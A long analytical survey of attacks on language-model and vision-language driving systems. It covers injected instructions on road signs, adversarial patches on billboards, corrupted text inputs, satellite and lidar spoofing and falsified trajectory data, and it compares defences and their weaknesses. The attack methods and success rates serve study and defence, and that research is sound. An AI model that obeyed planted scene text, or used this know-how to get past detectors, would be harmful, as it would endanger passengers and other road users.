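Asking what a careful person would do with the same view is a useful test, but it does not settle every case. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) had a simulated drone search for a police department's patrol car, and they put the department's name on a civilian car. The text gave no instruction but acted as a false label, which might also fool a person looking down from a height. An honest advertisement that directs customers to turn right poses the opposite problem, because there is no attacker, yet a car that obeys it makes the same mistake as in a prompt injection.

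Phantom objects, such as a projected pedestrian, and backdoors triggered by visible objects are separate problems.

### Why a model can take scenery for an instruction

A vision-language model converts everything it receives into the same kind of data. An image encoder turns small squares of the camera picture into lists of numbers, and a text encoder does the same for the developer's instructions. The language model then processes both together. Burbano and colleagues write this as

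y = f_l(f_v(I), f_t(p))

where I is the image, p the developer's text, f_v and f_t the two encoders, f_l the language model and y its answer. The formula has no input for who wrote the words in the picture, or whether that person has any authority over the car.

A model may well be able to distinguish the camera image from the developer's text, since they arrive through different encoders. But it can't ignore every instruction in the image, because the car has to obey stop signs and also road workers' hand-held signs, which may have unusual wording. A conventional sign detector recognises a fixed list of signs and usually ignores other boards. Developers use language models partly because they can read boards that are not on the list, and a prompt injection exploits that ability.

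The model may read the scene correctly and still give the wrong answer. In one test by Burbano and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o identified a robot ahead and the possibility that moving forward could cause a collision. It still recommended moving forward, citing a sign on the robot that suggested this was safe.

### Printed signs on recorded streets and a small robot

Burbano and colleagues tested GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, an 8-billion-parameter model that anyone can download. Their driving tests used DriveLM, a system that asks a model a series of questions about six camera images and has it choose an action. The researchers edited a sign into recorded images of real streets. They used software to search for effective wording and colours on one set of images, then tested the result on other images.

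On those new images, GPT-4o chose the attacker's action 81.9% of the time with a sign and 2.1% without one. InternVL chose it 51.3% of the time with a sign and 33.1% without one. The sign therefore added about 80 percentage points for GPT-4o and 18 for InternVL. Burbano and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o was easier to mislead because it reads text better.

The researchers also tested printed signs on a small robotic car. Another robot blocked its path, so the correct answer was to stop. GPT-4o gave the command to proceed in 4.3% of cases with no sign, 87.8% with a sign on the robot ahead, and 92.5% with a sign to one side. For InternVL, the figures were 17.4%, 54.3% and 42.1%. These are rates of wrong answers to photographs from the car's camera, not of how often the car would have hit the obstacle.

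The photographs varied in lighting and position, but Burbano and colleagues give no separate results for distance, blur or viewing angle. They also added artificial rain to their simulated drone images. With GPT-4o, rain reduced the success rate of the false police label from 91% to 80%, but did not change that of a sign that lured the drone to a crowded roof.

### How distance, blur and viewing angle change the result

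Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, measured these effects separately. They tested ten models in two simulators, one of city streets and one of building interiors, and then six of them on a small ground vehicle that sent camera images to a server and received movement commands back. Like the Duckiebot, the vehicle depended on a remote computer, but a language model chose its movements.

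In navigation tasks on the real vehicle, the attack success rate ranged from 80% for Meta's Llama 3.2 90B to 98% for three of the other models. In the simulated city, it ranged from 31% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 98%. The table shows the attack success rates on the real vehicle for three of the six models.

| Condition | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.2 90B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre away | 93 | 99 | 81 |
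| 3 metres away | 82 | 89 | 50 |
| 5 metres away | 36 | 28 | 5 |
| Clear image | 93 | 98 | 67 |
| Moderate blur | 78 | 75 | 64 |
| Strong blur | 30 | 39 | 25 |
| Seen head-on | 93 | 98 | 67 |
| Seen at 45° | 69 | 70 | 53 |
| Seen at 60° | 12 | 31 | 3 |

In tests by Ling and colleagues, the attack's success rate hardly changed when the viewpoint shifted by up to 20°, but at 60° it fell to between 3% and 31% across the six models. The results therefore support their description of the attack as "highly robust" to changes in viewpoint up to 20°, but not at 60°. Darkness mattered much less, with success rates of 55% to 97% at night.

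The five-metre limit, which is very close for a car, depends on how large the text appears in the picture. With the same camera, a board ten times as wide looks the same size from ten times as far away, so the results at 4 metres, 36% to 71%, would correspond to such a board at 40 metres. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 40 metres in just under three seconds, so a large sign could affect a decision while the car still has time to act on it.

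The viewing angle limits where an attacker can usefully put a sign. If a sign three metres to the side of the camera's path faces the oncoming car, the angle stays below 45° until the last three metres. Mounting the same sign flat against a roadside wall keeps the angle above 60° until the car is about five metres away. Most walls and parked vans would therefore be poor places for an injected instruction.

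The attack's success rate falls sharply when the text becomes harder to read. In the city simulator, the attack on GPT-4o worked 84% of the time when the object carrying the text filled 5% of the picture, but only 8% of the time when it filled 3%. Language also matters for some models. GPT-4 Turbo followed 98% of the English texts but only 19% of the Chinese ones, whereas GPT-4o followed 95% and 88%, respectively.

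Ling and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer contained the attacker's target word. Even if the vehicle had a good reason to stop, the answer "stop" would have counted as a success, so the highest percentages may slightly overstate the sign's effect.

### Patches on bus shelters and billboards

Burbano and colleagues found that adversarial patches were much less effective than readable signs. In the drone-landing task, a patch covering 5.5% of the picture misled another open model, LLaVA, 10% of the time. A patch covering 64% of the picture misled it 40% of the time, but nobody could place a patch that large unnoticed.

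Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, obtained far higher rates in the driving simulator CARLA. They compared Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, three vision-language systems built for driving. In one scene, a car approached a pedestrian crossing at 30 km/h and passed a bus shelter with a patch one metre square on its advertising panel, meant to make the model recommend accelerating. In the other, the car passed a billboard at 85 km/h with a patch two metres wide, meant to make the model recommend turning right into a concrete barrier.

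| Percentage of frames | Dolphins | OmniDrive | LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe advice at the crossing, with patch | 73.1 | 71.8 | 68.4 |
| Unsafe advice on the highway, with patch | 79.2 | 75.6 | 81.7 |
| Unsafe advice in both scenes, without patch | 3.8 | 5.1 | 6.3 |
| Pedestrian mentioned, without patch | 92.3 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| Pedestrian mentioned, with patch | 21.2 | 34.8 | 48.2 |

At the decision point ten metres before the crossing, the patch took up only 5% to 7% of the picture's width. A square patch of that width, seen head-on, covers less than 1% of the picture's area, far less than the patch that mostly failed against LLaVA. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because the models, tasks and methods differed. Burbano and colleagues optimised their patch only for the model's final choice, and they suspect that LLaVA's step-by-step reasoning resisted it. Fernandez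 and colleagues optimised theirs for a whole false answer, including a reason, such as the road being clear.

LeapVAD, which has a component for listing critical objects, still used a word for a pedestrian or a crossing in its descriptions of 48.2% of frames with the patch. But it avoided the unsafe recommendation to accelerate in only 31.6% of them. So in at least one frame in six, it used such a word and still recommended accelerating. The researchers searched the descriptions for keywords, so "no pedestrian" would also have counted as a mention, but the patch still seems to have affected more than the detection of people.

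Fernandez and colleagues sampled a frame every half second and found that the errors lasted for an average of 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive frames, or roughly three to four seconds. At 30 km/h, the car covers about 26 to 32 metres in that time, which is nearly the whole distance over which the patch was visible. A system that waited for several frames to agree would often get the same wrong answer from all of them.

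Fernandez and colleagues describe these experiments as closed-loop, but their results are percentages of frames with bad advice. They report no collisions or completed turns into the barrier. These percentages show that the advice stayed wrong throughout a simulated approach, but not what a car with its own safety checks would have done.

### Corrupted text given to Alpamayo

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models produce both a written explanation and a driving path, so researchers can check whether an attack on one affects the other. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) tested Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, predecessors of Alpamayo 2 Super. They corrupted the model's text input with random capitals, scrambled words and wrong characters, without changing the intended meaning or anything the cameras saw. Faulty speech recognition could produce similar errors, but a deliberate attacker would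 need a way to alter the text before it reached the model.

In an open-loop test on 195 recorded scenes, the researchers tried up to 100 corrupted versions of the text for each scene. They changed the meaning of Alpamayo 1's explanations in 76% to 89% of scenes, depending on which part of the explanation they targeted. For Alpamayo 1.5, which had extra training by trial and error, the range was 42% to 63%. They made the path at least a metre less accurate in only 34% of scenes for Alpamayo 1 and 12% for Alpamayo 1.5.

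They then ran a closed-loop test in a simulator built from 50 recorded drives, corrupting the text at random at each step without searching for a version that worked. An attack on the path counted as successful if the car strayed further from the reference route, over a sustained stretch, than it had with clean text. Attacks succeeded in 72% of the drives with Alpamayo 1 and 48% with Alpamayo 1.5. Small errors could accumulate in this test because each one changed the position from which the model planned its next movement.

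The 72% corresponds to 36 drives, but Teymoorianfard and colleagues report only about three or four additional collisions for Alpamayo 1. Alpamayo 1.5's safety results are hard to interpret. It often left the road even with clean text, and in some of those cases the corruption happened to prevent this.

Changes in the model's explanation were only weakly related to changes in its path. The model could describe the scene differently and drive much as before, or depart from its route while giving nearly the same explanation. A misleading sign may therefore change what a model writes with little effect on its steering, and a sensible explanation does not guarantee a safe path.

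Malicious instructions written in clean text had little effect on either model. Alpamayo 1's average path error was 0.93 metres with neutral text and between 0.84 and 0.88 metres with malicious instructions. This is encouraging for typed instructions, but the researchers did not test the same words on a sign. For corrupted text, simple software that removed stray characters and corrected words against a short vocabulary cut the rate of altered explanations from 84% to 43%.

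### What the attacker had to know

None of these attackers needed to see the inside of the model, but they needed different kinds of access.

| Test | What the attacker needed |
|---|---|
| Burbano and colleagues, readable signs | The vehicle's task, the developer's standing instructions and a copy of the model to query |
| Ling and colleagues, readable text | The name of the model or system |
| Fernandez and colleagues, patches | About 6,000 queries to a driving model for each patch, and control of an advertising panel |
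| Teymoorianfard and colleagues, corrupted text | A way to alter the text input; for the open-loop test, also up to 100 tries per scene |

The standing instructions may be the hardest of these to obtain for a production car. Burbano and colleagues argue that these instructions often appear in product documents or leak. Ling and colleagues avoid the problem by addressing the system by name. In a small demonstration, they gave four chatbots the name Nova and showed them pictures containing an instruction. All four obeyed the instruction when it was addressed to Nova and ignored it when addressed to Bob. The name of a cabin assistant is usually public, but a carmaker's driving model may have no name in its instructions.

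An attacker who does not know which model a car uses can prepare a patch on a different one. In their 2025 simulator study, Fernandez and colleagues tested patches made for one of three driving systems on the other two. The patches produced the attacker's intended output in 65% to 79% of frames, compared with 79% to 89% on the system they were made for, so they kept 73% to 91% of their original success. Transfer was strongest between systems with related image encoders, so carmakers that build on the same few encoders could share a weakness even if their driving models differ. However, all three systems were openly available research models, and none of these studies tested the patches on a carmaker's own model.

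### A closed road and an advertisement

An LLM-driven car cannot safely ignore all the text its cameras see, or obey all of it. If a passenger has told the car to drive straight on, ignoring all text would get it safely past a planted advertisement that says "TURN RIGHT" with an arrow, but would also take it past a genuine "Road closed" sign into the closed road. Obeying all text would make it stop at the closure, but also turn right at the advertisement.

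Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, tried both cases, each on a single edited street image. The unprotected model wrongly planned to turn right at the advertisement and to drive on past the closure. They call this problem trust boundary confusion. In ordinary software, a trust boundary separates commands from outside data, but a road sign is outside data that a vehicle must sometimes obey.

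Filtering out text does not solve the problem. Ling and colleagues found that blacking out all detected text protected best against their attack, but also removed the signs a vehicle needs. Blacking out only certain keywords kept more of the useful signs but let more attacks through, because an attacker can choose other words.

Chang and colleagues instead divide the work among three calls to the model. The first only lists all the text and symbols in the picture. The second compares that list with the user's instruction and with safety rules for the situation, then labels the text helpful or misleading. The third makes the plan, following helpful text in place of the user's instruction and ignoring misleading text. In the two street images, this led the car to stop at the closure and drive past the advertisement.

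The success rates were measured on two other tasks, editing pictures and handling objects. With the defence, misleading text succeeded in an average of 2.5% of cases across seven models, and most models followed more than 95% of the helpful text. The defence mainly improved how often models followed helpful text. GPT-4o rose from 65% to 99%, and GPT-5 from less than 4% to 97%. DeepSeek-VL, the weakest model, followed only 38% even with the defence.

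In the tests by Chang and colleagues, misleading text rarely worked, even without the defence. It succeeded against GPT-4o in 8% of cases, compared with about 82% for the signs of Burbano and colleagues. Burbano and colleagues had optimised their signs, but the question put to the model also differed. DriveLM asks what the vehicle should do, so a sign can supply the answer. In Chang and colleagues' tests, the sign had to override an instruction the user had already given. A driving model with a definite route might therefore resist signs better than one that receives an open question, although neither study tested this directly.

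The defence needs three model calls in sequence instead of one. At the model speeds that Parsa and colleagues estimate, three calls would take 174 milliseconds for a small vision-language model and 435 milliseconds for a VLA. Both are too slow for immediate control, and the VLA would be too slow even for a car with an onboard fallback. The defence might suit decisions made while the car is stationary, such as whether to use the oncoming lane. Chang and colleagues suggest training smaller models to do the first two steps.

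The first call also creates a new opening for attack, because it copies the words from a sign and passes them to the second call as ordinary text, where they may work as an instruction again. The researchers note that false announcements that the task was finished remained a threat for this reason. The defence was also weak against image noise that an attacker had optimised with full access to the model, and the misleading goal still succeeded in 34% to 56% of those cases. The researchers also argue that an attack is harder even for someone who knows of the defence, because the text must get past both the listing and the judging steps, but this argument is mainly theoretical.

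The second call can recognise that an advertisement has no authority over traffic, or that people visibly standing on a roof contradict a sign calling it safe. But however well it judges, it cannot distinguish a stolen "Road closed" sign from one the highway authority put there if both look right and stand in a plausible place. Burbano and colleagues point out that requiring proof of who issued an instruction works in a closed setting such as a household, but on a public street a car may have to respond to people it has never encountered.

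A developer could avoid some of these judgments with a simpler rule that lets text make the car more cautious but never less cautious. The car would stop for the closure and ignore the advertisement's instruction to turn. However, the rule would make false closures an easy way to block traffic, and it would prevent the car from following the roadworker's sign into the oncoming lane.

### A defence against patches and image noise

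*NutVLM* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that checks images for adversarial patches and for faint noise spread over the whole image. It does not assess whether a readable sign has authority.

NutVLM begins by having a small network reconstruct the camera image block by block. Parts that differ from normal images are harder to reconstruct and leave larger errors. A patch concentrates the errors in one area, while noise spreads them across the picture. To measure the difference, Peng and colleagues calculate each block's share e_b of the total error and then the entropy

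H = −Σ e_b log e_b

which is low when a few blocks contain most of the error and high when it is evenly spread. They combine a normalised version, H′, with C, the share of the error in the largest connected area:

concentration score = C × (1 − H′)^0.8

NutVLM treats the image as attacked if the errors are large or the score is high. If the score is high enough, it treats the attack as a patch and covers the patch with grey. Otherwise, it treats the attack as noise and adds corrective words to the developer's text if that text no longer matches the image well. The driving model needs no retraining.

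On a benchmark of questions for the Dolphins driving model, NutVLM improved the combined scores for accuracy and language quality by 4.89%. Across several models, the average gain was 3.83% against patches and 1.06% against noise. These gains are modest and measure the quality of answers, not how safely a car would drive. Grey masking could also hide an unusual but genuine sign from the model if the sign triggered a false alarm.

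Peng and colleagues tested the NutVLM defence against seven attacks. They define the attacker as someone who designs the image to mislead the driving model, but not also to evade the detector. An attacker who knew of NutVLM could try to make a patch that was easy to reconstruct or that spread its errors across several areas. It is not established whether NutVLM would withstand this, so the results apply only to attackers who do not adapt to it.

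### From answers about pictures to driving

An open-loop test can show that a model gives a dangerous answer to a particular picture. It can also compare signs, models and defences under identical conditions with little effort. The DriveLM results, the robot photographs and the NutVLM benchmark scores support claims of this kind.

These results are weaker evidence about accidents. A real car would photograph the sign many times as it approached, at first when the sign was too small to read and later from changing angles. Its radar might detect the obstacle regardless of the sign, and a separate component might reject the model's output. These differences mostly make an attack harder, but movement can also worsen its effects, as when small errors in Alpamayo's path accumulated in the simulator.

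One of the sign attacks did succeed in a closed-loop test, though with a simulated drone. Burbano and colleagues had GPT-4o choose between two roofs for an emergency landing while the view changed with the drone's movement. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but when the roof with debris had a sign, it landed there in 92% of runs. This is good evidence that a readable sign can control the outcome of a whole manoeuvre when nothing else checks the model's choice.

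The choice of models also limits how far the results apply to current cars. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 are general-purpose models from 2024, several generations old, while carmakers train their own models to output a path. Alpamayo is closer to what carmakers use, but its test used corrupted text rather than signs. None of the experiments put a misleading sign or patch in front of a production car. Fernandez and colleagues propose tests with physical displays on a closed course as the next step.

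## False positions, speeds and objects

Much of a driving model's input is ordinary data, such as the car's own position, the speed of the car ahead or a list of nearby objects. A false measurement is a wrong value in this data, and it contains no instruction. If the input gives the speed of the car ahead as 94 km/h when it is really 85, the model has no suspicious command to ignore.

Sensor noise scatters readings around the true value, so averaging several readings reduces the error. Averaging doesn't help if an attacker pushes every reading in the same direction. Sensors can also have steady errors without an attack. For example, a worn tyre is slightly smaller and turns faster, so the speed measured from the wheel is a little too high. False values within the range of such errors are hard to tell from genuine ones.

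A model misreads an image when it draws the wrong conclusion from accurate camera data, whereas a false measurement would give even a perfect model a wrong fact to start from. One attack can cause both if the car uses several models. For example, if an adversarial patch makes an object detector miss a pedestrian, the detector has misread the image, but a language model that receives only the detector's list of objects has received a false measurement.

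An attacker can mislead a car even when its sensor measurements are correct, so checking the sensors would not reveal the attack. *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), which predates LLM-driven cars, considers an attacker who drives a nearby car along a path designed to make the victim's car mispredict how traffic will move.

### A satellite position that drifts

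A receiver uses the arrival times of satellite signals to find its position, along with the messages they carry, which describe each satellite's orbit and clock. Xu, Han and colleagues (2022) explain in *SoK*, a survey of sensor spoofing, that a stronger false signal can make the receiver follow it instead of the real satellites. The attacker can then alter the apparent arrival times or the messages. A series of slight shifts can lead a vehicle to the wrong destination.

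A car can check the reported position against its own motion sensors. Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026), in *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving*, define the mismatch over one time step as

r = Δp − v Δt

where Δp is the movement between two satellite positions, v the velocity from the onboard sensors and Δt the time between the positions. Both movements have a direction as well as a length, so the check also covers sideways errors.

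Suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and receives a satellite position every second. Because these positions are noisy, the designer sets the alarm at a mismatch of 2 metres. If the reported position jumps 30 metres to the side, the alarm sounds at once. If it instead drifts sideways by half a metre each second, each mismatch is only a quarter of the threshold, but after seven seconds the position is wrong by 3.5 metres, about the width of a lane.

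The designer could add up the mismatches over ten seconds, which would make this drift 5 metres. But errors in the onboard sensors add up too. If the car's heading estimate is off by one degree, its calculated path moves 0.26 metres sideways every second, or 2.6 metres in ten. To avoid false alarms, the ten-second threshold would have to be about 4.6 metres.

| Cause of the mismatch | Over 1 second (alarm at 2 m) | Over 10 seconds (alarm at 4.6 m) | Time until position is 3.5 m wrong |
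|---|---|---|---|
| Jump of 30 m | 30 m | 30 m | At once |
| Drift of 0.5 m per second | 0.5 m | 5 m | 7 seconds |
| Drift of 0.2 m per second | 0.2 m | 2 m | 17.5 seconds |
| Heading error of 1°, no attack | 0.26 m | 2.6 m | Satellite position stays correct |

The longer check catches the faster drift, but only after the position is wrong by more than a lane's width. It never catches the slower drift, however long the period, because that drift grows more slowly than the heading error the designer must allow for. A more accurate heading sensor would let the check catch slower drifts, but not all of them. While the drift goes undetected, a car that relied on the position to stay in its lane would steer in the opposite direction to correct for the false drift.

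*Drift with Devil* (2020) showed that combining satellite positioning with other sensors, such as a lidar matched to a map, doesn't always help. Its attack, FusionRipper, falsifies only the satellite position and waits for moments when the combined estimate starts to follow it. The researchers tested the attack on six sensor recordings from real vehicles, with no language model. Given two minutes and the best settings, which a real attacker would first have to find, it pulled the estimate far enough to take a car off the road in at least 97% of attempts, and into the wrong lane of traffic in at least 91.3%. Successful attacks took less than 35 seconds on average.

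*Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023) proposes lane detection as a defence against sideways shifts in a car's calculated position. If that position is near the edge of a lane but the camera shows the car in the middle, one of them must be wrong. This check doesn't depend on adding up small movements, but it works only where the camera can see the lane markings. Replacing satellite positioning with lidar would not remove the risk of spoofing, since *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports spoofing the lidar-based positioning of a real robot as it travelled a long distance.

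Sabir and colleagues try to improve on a fixed threshold with a neural network that receives the size of the mismatch relative to normal sensor error, how fast the mismatch is changing, and how fast that rate is changing. Its F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 0.95 and 0.98 on two of the three parts of a dataset from a real vehicle. In one part, it detected both marked attacks within four samples of their start. However, a drift at a constant rate, like those in the table, produces a constant mismatch. Soon after the drift begins, the two measures of change return to normal, and only the size of the mismatch can reveal it.

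### Comparing the satellite track with what the car sees

A vision-language model can make a rougher comparison. In *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation*, Aldeen, Irfan and colleagues (2026) trained two such models to classify a car as going straight, turning left, turning right or standing still, using four seconds of camera images and changes in speed, acceleration and turning rate. The system raised an alarm if the satellite track implied a different motion.

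The researchers recorded real drives in Tuscaloosa, Alabama, and afterwards replaced the satellite track with a false one, without transmitting any signals. Both models detected all ten turns that the false track showed in the wrong direction and all 20 clips in which a stationary car appeared to move. When the track froze while the car drove on, one model detected 56 of 60 clips and the other 53. The samples are small, and the clips are not independent tests because they overlap in time.

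The language model may add little when the position is frozen, because comparing satellite speed with wheel speed reveals the contradiction immediately, and in this system that comparison triggers the model. In most of the missed clips, the model wrongly concluded that the car had stopped. The camera seems more useful for turns, because overall accuracy at recognising manoeuvres was 95% with video and 82% to 86% without it. Each model call took about half a second, so the system skips the call while speed and turning rate are steady. Aldeen and colleagues exclude slow drift from their detector's scope, because a car that is half a lane off course is still "going straight".

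### What a signature on satellite data proves

Europe's Galileo system lets receivers check where their navigation data came from through Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), which became operational on 24 July 2025. The satellites send an authentication code that depends on both the navigation data and a secret key, which they publish later. The receiver stores the data and the code, then recalculates the code once the key is published to see if it matches. To forge a matching code, an attacker would need the key before its publication. The receiver can also verify that the key belongs to Galileo.

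This works only if the receiver's clock is roughly right. If the clock is too far behind, the receiver may accept data forged with a key that is already public. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication adds another layer of protection* therefore calls for a trusted time source accurate to within five minutes. *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (2025) describes attacks that exploit the receiver's clock.

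Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *GalSAS-SDR-SIM* that OSNMA authenticates the navigation message but not the signal's arrival time, which the receiver uses to calculate its distance to the satellite. False timing combined with genuine navigation data can pass the check and still produce a false position. Galileo is developing a second service to close this gap. A receiver will record short samples of an encrypted ranging signal and test them once it has the key. Like OSNMA, this service can only confirm a signal after the receiver has recorded it.

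ESA's *Galileo vs. spoofing* (2026) reports that OSNMA receivers, which check signatures on navigation messages, could distinguish genuine messages from altered ones in test vehicles in Norway. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) acknowledges that the service doesn't prevent spoofing or protect against jamming. Since December 2025, all newly registered trucks and buses in the EU have needed a tachograph with OSNMA, but this device records drivers' hours and doesn't steer the vehicle. Aldeen and colleagues write that most automated vehicles now in use have receivers that cannot process such signatures. ESA, however, expects many receivers to need only new software, which carmakers would still have to supply.

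Even a perfect signature check would only let the car reject the false position. The car would then have to navigate without satellites, as it does under jamming.

### Phantom objects and missing ones

A lidar measures distance by timing reflections of its own laser light. If an attacker makes it register reflections that never happened, the car may detect an obstacle on an empty road. Xu and colleagues give the example of a car that brakes hard on a motorway for a phantom obstacle and is hit by the car behind. The opposite attack removes a real obstacle from the data.

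*PhantomLiDAR* (2024) tested both effects on five commercial lidars using electromagnetic interference. The researchers added more than 16,000 false points to one model's data, and they could hide an object with the interference source 5 metres away. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues attacked a moving experimental vehicle that ran self-driving software. They tested at night on a private road, with a licensed driver, and limited the object-hiding tests to 5 km/h for safety. Neither study used a language model or a production car.

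Some phantom pedestrians are projected images. The camera correctly records the projected light, but a lidar detects no body there. Comparing data from different sensors should expose this trick and many lidar attacks.

The comparison must check more than whether the objects line up. In a case study in *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception* (2025), false lidar data places a pedestrian further from the car but in the same direction, so the pedestrian's position still matches the camera image but the car has less room to stop than it calculates. The proposed defence uses each sensor's data to describe how objects relate to one another, then looks for contradictions between the two descriptions. The paper demonstrates this on a few recorded and simulated scenes, so the defence's error rate in traffic is unknown.

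Detection that uses two sensors can also fail when both measure accurately. *Agent-OBJ* (2026) found in tests on recorded street data that a single specially shaped object could worsen both camera-only detection and detection that combines camera and lidar. The sensors measure a real object but the software misinterprets it, so agreement between the sensors is weak evidence that the software is right.

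### One changed number in a traffic forecast

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Robustness of LLM-enabled vehicle trajectory prediction under data security threats*, tested how a language model reacts to small false values. They trained the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 on highD, a collection of drone recordings of German motorways. The model receives a written description of one vehicle's recent path, speed and acceleration, and the speeds and distances of its neighbours. It predicts the vehicle's position for each of the next four seconds and whether the vehicle will change lanes.

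The attack changes one value for one neighbouring vehicle by at most 10%. If the vehicle is travelling at 85.4 km/h, the false speed can be from 76.9 to 94 km/h. The researchers assumed that an attacker could falsify a sensor reading or a V2X message and query the model, but not see inside it. They used software to search for the most damaging change in each of 1,000 test scenes.

The average position error after four seconds rose 29%, from 0.70 to 0.90 metres. The F1 score for lane changes fell from 92 to 81 out of 100. Random changes of the same size had no clear effect, so the damage came from choosing the right value to change. However, *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) found that accidental bit errors in the text given to driving models distorted their reasoning and paths, though such errors can leave text that is not a plausible number.

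An extra 20 centimetres after four seconds matters little on a motorway. The lane forecasts are more worrying. Without the attack, the model recognised every vehicle that was going to stay in its lane, but with the attack, only 76%. A car that acted on such forecasts might brake for a lane change that never came, though Wang and Liu's open-loop test could not show whether it would.

They also compared four versions of the model:

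| Version of Llama 2 | Position error after 4 s, normal | Under attack | Lane-change F1, normal | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion parameters, full training | 0.70 m | 0.90 m | 92 | 81 |
| 13 billion parameters, shorter training | 0.71 m | 0.75 m | 90 | 84 |
| 7 billion parameters | 0.88 m | 0.89 m | 87 | 80 |
| 13 billion parameters, with written reasoning | 0.69 m | 0.77 m | 95 | 88 |

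Wang and Liu conclude that accuracy trades off against robustness. The fully trained model supports this, as it did slightly better than the briefly trained one in normal conditions and worse under attack. They suggest that longer training made it rely too heavily on exact values. The evidence on model size is weaker, because the larger model lost more of its accuracy under attack but still ended up about level with the smaller one. The trade-off is not inevitable, since the version that wrote out its reasoning was the most accurate in normal conditions and had the best lane forecasts under attack. However, writing out the reasoning takes extra time.

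Conventional forecasting models are also vulnerable. *SA-Attack* (2024) more than doubled the average error of two such models by altering vehicles' paths, and the more accurate model was also the more sensitive. Wang and Liu did not test their attack on conventional models, so it is unclear whether language models are more vulnerable.

The attack would be hard to carry out on a moving car. It needs dozens of queries for each scene, and the traffic would have changed before the search finished. An attacker would need a change that worked across many scenes, and Wang and Liu leave finding one to future research. Their example of the model's input also suggests a simple defence. The input includes two seconds of past positions for the predicted vehicle, but only current values for its neighbours. A 10% error in a speed of 85 km/h is 2.4 metres per second, so within two seconds the neighbour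 would be almost 5 metres from where the false speed implied. Software could notice this by comparing successive distances, which a model with a single snapshot cannot do.

Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026) doubt that numerical checks of this kind are enough. Their commentary in the journal *Security and Safety*, *Problems and challenges in LLM-based intelligent traffic motion prediction under cyberattacks*, includes no experiments. Engineers traditionally detect false data by looking for differences between measurements and a physical model of the system. Yang, Gao and colleagues argue that a language model can make an error of meaning, such as mistaking a stopping vehicle for a moving one, that creates no immediate numerical difference.

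They propose converting the model's verbal predictions into numbers that software can compare with a physical forecast. If the model predicts a lane change, for example, the vehicle should soon move sideways faster and have less time before it reaches the lane boundary. They also recommend running a conventional predictor in parallel and limiting the language model to advising a controller that engineers can verify. Limiting the model's role this way would reduce the harm from a bad forecast even if nobody detected the attack.

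Yang and colleagues warn that a gradual attack could make the model's parameters drift. Answering queries does not change a model's parameters, so this could happen only if the maker continued to train it on data from the road. Even if the parameters stayed fixed, a slow change in the input could still mislead the model.

### HUDSON

Language models can also check for false data. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (Song, Ozmen and colleagues, 2024) presents HUDSON, an early attempt that uses a language model to check whether a scene makes sense before choosing a manoeuvre. The paper first tests four earlier driving systems based on language models. False object data led these systems to crash or break traffic rules in 63% of cases. Some relied entirely on the latest data. One detected that a stop sign had turned into a speed limit sign but still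 did not brake.

HUDSON converts the output of the car's detection and tracking software into a written description of several successive moments. It instructs the LLM to look for objects that don't belong in the setting, movements that don't fit an object's speed, and objects that suddenly change or vanish. If the LLM finds a contradiction, it should use the earlier moments to estimate where things are. The researchers call its explanations causal reasoning, but it mainly checks for consistency. The LLM does not receive the camera image, so an attacker can falsify values in the description but cannot add a written command.

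In 3,300 cases simulated in CARLA, GPT-4 detected 83.3% of the attacks and chose a safe manoeuvre in 86.4%. In a smaller set of 330 cases, it chose safely only 14.5% of the time without the special instructions. Two smaller models, Llama 3 and Gemma, chose safely in 74% and 80% of cases with them. The overall figures for GPT-4 conceal large differences:

| False data | Attack detected (%) | Safe manoeuvre (%) | Attacker's aim |
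|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label for a sign or vehicle | 100 | 100 | Crash |
| Real object removed | 100 | 100 | Crash |
| Phantom vehicle | 96.7 | 100 | Needless stop |
| Phantom stop sign | 90 | 13.3 | Needless stop |
| Phantom pedestrian | 71.7 | 76.7 | Needless stop |
| Vehicle moved into the car's path | 97.2 | 100 | Needless stop |
| Pedestrian moved into the car's path | 25.2 | 72.5 | Needless stop |
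| Vehicle moved out of the car's path | 48 | 45 | Crash |
| Pedestrian moved out of the car's path | 58.8 | 92.5 | Crash |

GPT-4's errors about the lane of the vehicle ahead are more dangerous than its errors with the phantom stop sign, although the stop sign has the lowest success rate. When false data showed the vehicle ahead in a different lane from its real one, GPT-4 made an unsafe choice in 55% of cases. It usually identified the phantom stop sign as suspicious but stopped anyway, which is defensible when the sign might be real. The success rates also include cases in which the model chose safely without detecting the attack, for example because it slowed down for a pedestrian.

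Song and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 100 scenes without an attack. It always chose a safe manoeuvre, though it was unnecessarily cautious in ten scenes. It raised seven false alarms by calling scenes inconsistent, five of them because the road was empty. In the other two, a simulator fault had changed a vehicle's identification number, so GPT-4 had detected a real error in the data, but not an attack.

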